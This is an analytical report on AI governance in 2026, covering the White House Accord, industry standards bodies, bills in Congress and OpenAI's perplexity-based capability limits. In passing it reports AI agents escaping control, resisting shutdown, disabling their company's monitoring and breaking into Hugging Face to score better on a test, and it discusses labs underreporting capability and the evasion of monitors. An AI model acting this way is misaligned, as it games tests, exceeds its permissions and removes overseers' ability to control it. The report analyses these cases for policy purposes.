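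The weakness is that OpenAI judges its own safety case. People who believe the company must not fall behind will find a borderline case more convincing, even if they are trying to be honest. The pause and the cancelled release both followed failures that were hard to dispute, an escaped agent and a model that failed its tests, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model looked mostly fine, its own researchers disagreed and Anthropic was about to release something better. An outside auditor would make the most difference in that situation, and Altman says he supports independent auditors.

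虎嗅网 goes further, arguing that if every company believes it must stay ahead to make AI safe, then every company has a reason to speed up and nobody is left to say when to stop. Anthropic can use Altman's argument against OpenAI, and a Chinese lab can use it against both. The argument also has no time limit, so it will apply just as well in October 2027, when OpenAI has chosen its path and is waiting for others to accept it. Landymore, writing after the November proposal, mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if he had no influence over it.

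Altman's defenders can reply that pausing alone would achieve very little. If OpenAI is three months ahead of the next lab and stops for a year, the most advanced AI is delayed by three months, and a less careful company may build it. If OpenAI isn't ahead, its pause causes no delay. OpenAI would also lose much of its influence over any agency that governments later set up.

This is a good argument against one lab stopping alone for a year, but a much weaker one against slowing down at all. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model with full knowledge, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 75 to 67 percent, because the remaining teams are under less pressure. That assumes the lab that drops out was no more careful than the others, which OpenAI would dispute. A short delay sets a lab back much less than dropping out and gives rivals a chance to match it, a risk Anthropic took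 in November.

OpenAI could reduce its own risk by offering to delay its next training run by six weeks if Anthropic and Google did the same and let an outside evaluator confirm the delay. If they refused, OpenAI would have lost nothing. In the payoff table, a lab that makes such an offer never ends up with 0, as long as the evaluator notices cheating quickly. The labs would need to check the plan with antitrust lawyers, and it wouldn't bind developers in China. But it needs no treaty, and OpenAI could make the offer well before its one-year deadline.

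## US oversight taking shape at the same time

In the week Altman described an international agency to his staff, a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting. The leading labs were planning a standards body, and by December Congress had three major bills to consider. The summer's security incidents prompted much of this activity. Although these plans are all American, they bear on Altman's first path, because OpenAI had argued in September that the United States needed credible rules at home before it could lead other countries.

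### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, not Altman, signed for OpenAI. The heads of other companies attended the same White House lunch but did not sign. They included the head of Microsoft, which builds its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as AFP noted in *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

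Despite its title, the accord covers ordinary AI. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. The new federal term includes even a chatbot that helps people with passport forms. The accord has no separate rules for the systems Altman discussed with his staff, which would be far more capable than people.

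Zuckerberg came up with the idea. He sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and their conversation led to a draft that Zuckerberg sent round before the lunch. Huang helped win support for it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

The text is under 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

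1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

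These layers would have applied to much of what went wrong at OpenAI, including the failed shutdown in September and the disabled monitoring in October. Under the accord, the internal team is responsible for checking that such safeguards work.

The arrangement looks a lot like how large American companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Companies do this partly because Congress tightened the rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to check against, misleading an auditor is a crime, and a board created by Congress inspects the auditors. The AI companies have only agreed to meet regularly and work out standards together, which Musk described as "grading each other's homework".

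Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that ignored it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told them that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. The accord doesn't change the race, because a company can meet all four commitments without slowing its training.

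Still, a public promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. A case about internal safety controls would be harder, because consumers rarely rely on them when choosing a chatbot. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

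### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force is in charge of the accord, and Trump announced its leaders on 4 October, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that experience may help because the scheme borrows heavily from financial auditing. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

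The task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but had no new penalty to impose.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence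 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and announced the following.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to keep watch on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
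| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have a start date but no date for finishing their work. They will start a month before the companies must have standards for them to check. The commitment to hold the board meeting is even weaker, since the White House wrote only that each company "will aim" to hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

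Four weeks is very little time to hire a good auditor. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered one question at one company. Six companies now need auditors for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the behaviour of models in training, and few organisations can do that work. METR also took no payment from Anthropic, but an auditor under the accord may depend on the company it audits for its fee. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm and giving it little access.

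### Hassabis's proposal and the Standards Authority

The labs had been looking for an option between government rules and no rules. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Labs would voluntarily give it their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

The US government already had a similar arrangement. Under an order Trump signed in June, labs could give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, for a review of up to 30 days. The agencies could not approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Hassabis's proposed body would be a more permanent place to run such tests. But a test 30 days before release happens after training, too late to have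 prevented most of the summer's breaches.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight for it, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They decided to proceed without that oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group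 Takes Shape*.

Under the plan, independent assessors would work inside the labs, and the labs would report incidents to the authority. The assessors could see models during training, which is a big advantage over Hassabis's 30 days. An assessor at OpenAI in late June might have asked why the company was letting a test continue after an alarm. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It moves them between sites because people who work beside a plant's staff for years may start to see things as the staff do, and AI assessors would face the same risk.

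Whether the authority should test models itself is still in dispute. A single tester could compare all the labs' models by the same methods, and no lab could choose a more lenient one. But it would need a lot of computing power and some of the same specialists the labs are trying to hire. It would also hold every member's secrets, and a company outside the founding three might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a body its competitors had set up. If the authority only set standards and approved outside testers, it would be cheaper and could start sooner, but it would know only what those testers passed on.

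The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks because FINRA depends on the government for its power. It can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. A standards authority without government oversight would have no equivalent of the SEC above it, and a lab that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models.

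American nuclear operators tried something closer to the labs' plan. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts visit each plant and grade it. The operators take the grades seriously because an accident at one plant threatens all of them, and because their insurer uses the grades to set premiums. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The plant closed to overhaul its management only in 1987, when the federal regulator ordered it to after learning that staff had slept on duty. Peer pressure probably worked better at other plants because everyone knew the regulator could shut them down.

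财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency, also raises doubts about whether the rest of the industry will accept the authority and how it will divide the work with government. Industry acceptance is the more urgent issue because Meta, xAI and Microsoft are not among the founders, and a lab that follows the standards while a close competitor ignores them faces the same race Altman described.

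### Proposed laws

Unlike these plans, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model that could cross the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers would also undergo two independent assessments a year.

The financial threshold is lower than it sounds. NotPetya, a computer virus that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. A model that could help someone build a more damaging virus might qualify even if it posed no danger to life. The department would also need a rule for how likely the harm must be to satisfy the word "could", because almost any capable model could contribute to a disaster in some imaginable chain of events. If the rule were too strict, officials wouldn't have enough proof to act until the disaster happened.

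Two assessments a year may also be too few. If a lab trains a new frontier model every two months, each assessment has to cover three models, and the oldest may have been in use for months. The number of models per assessment will grow as AI speeds up research, unless the law ties assessments to new models instead of the calendar.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, as the news site Transformer (2026) describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how the government would use these powers:

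- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models harmed others through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

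Schiff's bill is the kind of law that Altman told the Senate in 2025 would be disastrous. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the "speed limit" he was looking for in October 2026, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028. OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, four months earlier.

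None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Trump could veto whatever the next Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. On the day he signed the accord, he promised not to support calls for "guardrails". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

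For now, the binding rules come from the states, and the three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. California's definition of a catastrophe, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, is almost the same as the one in Anthropic's draft. But under California's law, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face in July, the worst case OpenAI has disclosed, would probably not have had to be reported.

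### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Zuckerberg and Huang object that such rules entrench large firms. The basic point is sound, because compliance costs money whatever a company's size. Suppose assessments, lawyers and reports cost $30 million a year. OpenAI, with sales of nearly $70 billion a year, would spend about 0.04 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 30 percent. Investors might not fund the start-up as a result.

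Something like this happened after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside companies they used for things like advertising and visitor statistics by about 15 percent in the short run. The market for these services became about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining ground on smaller firms. The law applied to companies of every size, but websites thought the big suppliers were a safer choice.

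Supporters of frontier rules reply that these rules can exempt small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would be exempt. For a company just above that line, the same $30 million would be 6 percent of revenue, a real burden but much less than the cost of the chips. The need for computing power already keeps most companies out of frontier AI, and a safety assessment adds little to that barrier. A start-up that did build a model able to kill 50 people would be as dangerous as a large company with the same model.

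This reply works well for the cost of compliance, but it doesn't address the possibility that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic conduit, which an American standards association was about to approve for use in buildings. The largest steel producer and its allies recruited new members, paid for them to attend the association's meeting, and voted down the plastic conduit 394 to 390. A plastic producer sued under antitrust law, and in 1988, after years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company was not immune.

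An AI standards body could do similar damage with a more respectable argument. Its members might agree that a safe developer must be able to switch a model off after release. OpenAI and Anthropic can do that because their customers use the models through the companies' own servers, but a developer that publishes models for anyone to download can't. The standard might be right, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a serious problem, but it would also eliminate some of the cheapest competitors of the companies proposing it.

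So the objection seems strongest against self-regulation, which Zuckerberg and Huang themselves helped to arrange. Under their accord, six very large companies meet to agree on standards, and no small developer has a seat. A government regulator can be captured too, but it has to publish its rules and defend them in court. Both men also have commercial reasons to oppose a power to halt training, since Nvidia sells the chips used for training and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading labs. That doesn't make them wrong about small companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their own interests in supporting such a power.

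### How the plans compare with an international agency

| Plan | Who it covers | Legal force | Access to models | Power to stop a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | None | Through an auditor each company hires | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | Labs that choose to take part | None | Tests up to 30 days before release | None while testing is voluntary |
| Standards Authority | Three founders, and any labs that join | None without a law behind it | Assessors inside the labs; its own testing is in dispute | None over a lab that leaves |
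| Anthropic's draft | Developers of models that could cause the specified harm | Federal law, if passed | Two independent assessments a year | The Commerce Department could halt training or use |
| Three proposals in Congress | Developers of frontier models | Federal law, if passed | Government evaluations; evaluators inside companies under the SAFE AI Act | The government could block dangerous models |
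| Agency in Altman's talk | Every country with frontier developers | Enforced safety standards | Not settled | Not settled |

The accord is the furthest from an international agency. Its most useful contribution may be to teach outsiders how to examine companies' controls, since six companies will have to let them do so. An agency would need to hire people with that experience, and hardly any exist yet.

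The Standards Authority could extend to other countries more easily than a law could, since a private body can admit a French or Canadian lab without a treaty. But to join, Chinese developers would have to let assessors from a body founded by their American competitors work inside their laboratories, which Beijing would be unlikely to allow.

Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress come closest to giving a regulator the powers of an international agency. In some respects they go further than the IAEA, which cannot order a reactor to shut down. However, Congress can regulate a Chinese company's business in the United States but can't send an evaluator to its data centres in China. An international AI agency would still rely heavily on national regulators. Once other countries had regulators too, it could check an American regulator's records much as the IAEA checks each country's nuclear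 accounts.

AFP reported that on 21 September a group of over 20 countries, Germany and Canada among them, asked for the most advanced models to undergo compulsory tests and outside reviews. The five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) did not sign.

Washington and Beijing agreed during Xi's visit in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was not keen on doing more. "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading," he told reporters on the day he signed the accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The channel is limited, but it includes China, unlike the accord, the Standards Authority and the bills.

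## OpenAI's November proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

On 30 November, less than two months after the talk, OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on how far AI may get ahead of people. Altman and Greg Brockman signed the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to increase what people can do while leaving people in charge of the future, and they give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence.

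This was the first public proposal on the subject in Altman's name since the October talk, but the thinking behind it was older. In early November, he wrote on X that people should not cede control to superintelligence and that this "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026).

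### Limits that can move

Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first is that superintelligence should be limited in how smart it becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each new level of capability.

The limits would apply even if researchers solved alignment. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) that Altman and Brockman think a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Even if such an AI explained itself or stopped when asked, people who couldn't follow its plans would be approving things they didn't understand, and in practice the AI would be making the decisions.

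Constantin writes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, given OpenAI's record. In June its staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and in October two of its agents weakened the company's internal monitoring.

A lab could test its monitors by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many they catch, but a perfect score would not prove the monitors reliable. A monitor that misses a few cases could still catch every planted one by luck. An agent trying to hide something may also be harder to catch than an example researchers wrote. Whoever decides when monitoring is good enough would have to allow for both problems.

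### How perplexity works

A limit on capability needs a scale. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". (It has nothing to do with the search company of the same name.)

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant or agent, for instance by rewarding good answers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining. If the model gave probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> to the N tokens that actually came next, then

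perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four tokens in a text. A probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit of surprise and a probability of 1/4 as 2 bits, so the average is 1.5 bits. The perplexity is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

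OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of this number, which researchers call the loss. In the example the loss is 1.04.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argues for treating this as a measure of intelligence. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent. The four tokens in the example would take 6 bits to store, and a model that predicted them better would need fewer. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to infer something about what the program is for.

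### Pachocki's scores

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on internal source code that it keeps out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main scores from Pachocki's essay. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the loss, and the typical probability is a geometric mean.

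| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small differences in these figures correspond to large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes, while the model at 0.76 was doing original mathematics. Used for compression, that model would need 23 percent less space than GPT-3.5 to store the same code.

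The range that Pachocki expects to be transformative starts 0.06 below the mathematics model, less than half the distance between GPT-4 and that model. He thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If it does, OpenAI's models could reach the range before the company's deadline for choosing a path.

Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see from the scores where OpenAI stands, but said shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. Anthropic, by contrast, had redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's progress in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own scores, and four days later, on 4 December, Anthropic cofounder Jared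 Kaplan released the company's loss curve.

The scores also show OpenAI's pretraining improving much faster in 2026 than before. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the graph came from how OpenAI measured progress. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, because OpenAI admits its test uses only a small amount of code.

### Can labs compare their scores?

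For now, the labs' losses aren't comparable because, as Kaplan pointed out, each lab tests its models on its own code. A lab whose engineers write repetitive code would get a lower loss than a rival with an equally good model and more varied code.

The way a lab divides text into tokens also changes the score. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 27. One lab's tokeniser, the software that divides the text, splits the passage into 30 tokens, so its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token. The other lab's tokeniser splits it into 27 longer tokens, so its model has an average loss of 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own scores may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

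This problem is easy to solve by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Both models in the example then score 0.27. Different test texts are a harder problem. Labs would have to use the same text, and nobody could publish it, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. Some outside body would need to keep the text secret and run the test on unreleased models, or at least watch the labs run it. Comparable scores therefore require part of the inspection system that Altman and Brockman left out.

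A developer may train its model on a benchmark's questions to raise its score, but a lab near a capability limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. It could choose a difficult test text, or leave most computer code out of pretraining and add it afterwards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Pachocki prefers perplexity because people can game standard benchmarks, and that Kaplan thinks they can game perplexity too. Both seem to be right. Perplexity still has an advantage because it is calculated directly from the probabilities a model assigns, and a model that has only been through pretraining is probably less able to underperform on purpose than a finished agent.

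### What a limit on pretraining would miss

The more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from post-training, the source of much recent progress. GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The Rupture Brief cites these figures from Kaplan's post and notes that the gap opened after pretraining. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

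OpenAI's graph shows the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to the end of 2025. The limit would have mattered much more in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

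In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI would still improve under a limit on perplexity. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and whose base models have the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). The result was similar whether he calculated perplexity on code, web text or other training data. If it also holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

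Even that may be too optimistic, because labs that couldn't improve pretraining would move their researchers and chips to post-training. Kaplan expects them to expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to score well in ways its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test, although no public evidence shows that reinforcement learning was the cause. A badly designed limit could slow AI down and also make it less safe.

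Perplexity still looks better than a fixed limit on computing power, because it also reflects gains in training efficiency. A METR researcher who writes under the name Tenobrus made this point in favour of OpenAI's measure, without being sure it was exactly the right one. Inspectors could count chips to see who could train a large model, and use perplexity to check the models they trained.

Labs can also forecast the loss before training starts. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code. A lab could use the same method to predict whether a planned run would cross the limit, and could stop the run at that point.

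But nobody can forecast what a model will be able to do at a given loss. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", Yudkowsky wrote about OpenAI's graph. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess, and the dangerous abilities might arrive earlier, at 0.72. To be safe, the labs would have to stop well before they expected trouble, and they would probably disagree about how much earlier to stop.

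Anthropic wants to compare progress on several measures at once. A rule could set one limit for pretraining and another for the finished system, so that a lab couldn't evade it by moving effort from one stage to the other. Such a rule would be more complicated to negotiate, but a limit on perplexity alone leaves out too much to be worth a treaty.

### What the proposal leaves out

Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but give no procedure for deciding.

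The missing penalty matters because OpenAI argues for shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. Without a penalty, a lab that keeps to the limit could still fall behind one that ignores it. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that the labs want to slow down, but that a company acting alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't slow down.

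In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher in online education, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is right about its present effect, since no lab has to change its plans because of it. But a limit that loosens only on evidence is still a limit, because labs would have to stay below the first threshold indefinitely if monitoring didn't get good enough. Pachocki seems to take this possibility seriously, and said in December that the industry "must establish a stopping point". Whether the limit ever stops a lab depends on who judges the evidence.

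Other reactions were more favorable, mostly to the scores themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit in many schemes for pacing AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the release as one step toward a way to measure capabilities. But neither he nor Kaplan accepted perplexity as the only measure for a limit, and Anthropic has not agreed to OpenAI's rule.

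### Anthropic's speed limit and other proposals

Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He called it an early outline of possible legislation. The policy framework that Anthropic had promised in October wasn't due until January. The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

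OpenAI would limit how capable AI gets before safeguards catch up, while Amodei would limit how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next. Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If AI had cut the time needed to build a new generation to six weeks, and the required wait were added to that, each generation would take 102 to 132 days instead of 42, making progress about two and a half to three times slower.

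A waiting period is easier to check than a capability limit, because inspectors need only dates and records of how the lab used its model. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which level of capability is dangerous. But it never stops development, so after enough generations the labs would reach any level, whether or not they had good safeguards. OpenAI's limit would hold them at a threshold but wouldn't slow them down before they reached it. The two proposals would work better together than either alone.

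Amodei is also less willing than Pachocki to talk about stopping. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. These positions differ more in tone than in substance, since both companies intend to continue as long as they think they can do so safely.

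Support for some kind of coordination extends beyond the chief executives. Constantin counts a July statement by 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs among the earlier calls that the November proposal builds on. Employees can't commit their companies, but they would be among the first to know if a lab had secretly passed a limit. Britain has been pushing for an agreement in the G20, the group of large economies. The G20 includes China, which a deal between American labs can't bind, but it works by consensus and its agreements have no legal force.

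### Has OpenAI chosen the agency?

The November proposal fits the first of Altman's paths, an international agency, better than the other two. Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against both merging the labs and letting one company win. They want several labs to keep building AI under the same rules, as labs would under such an agency.

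But the proposal lacks an agency. In the talk, Altman described an organisation that would enforce safety standards on every developer. In November, he and Brockman described some of the standards but named nobody to enforce them. Altman may have had the White House Accord in mind as the forum. When Pachocki's essay came out, Altman wrote that the labs had already agreed to develop standards under the accord and that a discussion of perplexity could help with this. The accord has no penalties, but it sets a January deadline for minimum standards, so it could produce a shared measure long before governments agreed on an inspector.

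The proposal is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told governments in September, when it promised that its international standards would not be licences or approval requirements. If a lab has to prove that its safeguards work before it passes a threshold, someone has to accept or reject the proof. OpenAI hasn't said whether it wants a regulator or the lab itself to do this. If a regulator decides, the rule is in effect a licence, and if the lab decides, the rule is a promise much like the one Altman had already made to the UN.

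OpenAI has probably not chosen a path yet. It has settled on something an agency could measure, but has ruled out little except a race with no limits. The proposal would count as choosing the first path only if it included a body with access to unreleased models and the power to refuse a lab permission to go further. OpenAI could add such a body without changing either of its principles.

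## How the press reported the talk

The Information's headline described the path Altman had called terrible, in which a single firm melts everyone else's GPUs. The headline left out his objection to that path and the agency he seemed to prefer. The free summary below it is calmer and presents three industry proposals for developing AI safely, but it cuts off as it begins to describe one, so readers without a subscription would not learn about the agency from it.

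The choice is easy to defend. Altman had been calling for an agency since 2023, so a chief executive telling his staff about melting competitors' chips was more newsworthy. The headline's verb, "describes", is also accurate, since it doesn't imply that he supported anything. But the remark about GPUs soon drew more attention than the rest of the talk. Two days later, 虎嗅网 wrote that the remark had become the most striking part of foreign coverage and that Chinese media were quoting it widely.

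The known retellings of the talk are from China, Pakistan and Colombia. None has turned up from the United States, France or Japan, though some may exist.

### Headlines and openings

The News International published its account on 20 October, and 新智元 and 虎嗅网 followed a day later. Colombia's Semana published *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, describió los 3 posibles finales* (2026) on 27 October. 龙's article on Wallstreetcn is undated.

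| Account | Country | Date | Focus of the headline | Focus of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | United States | 19 October | One firm melting the others' GPUs | Three industry proposals for safe AI |
| The News International | Pakistan | 20 October | One company dominating all rivals | The same |
| 新智元 | China | 21 October | One maker of the strongest AI, or melted GPUs | A merger of three bitter rivals |
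| 虎嗅网 | China | 21 October | Who may decide the future of superintelligence | Who may decide whether AI development continues |
| Semana | Colombia | 27 October | Three endings to the AI race, with the words "Es terrible" | One company leaving its rivals behind |
| 龙 | China | Undated | A range from international regulation to one dominant company | Three futures that could reshape the industry |

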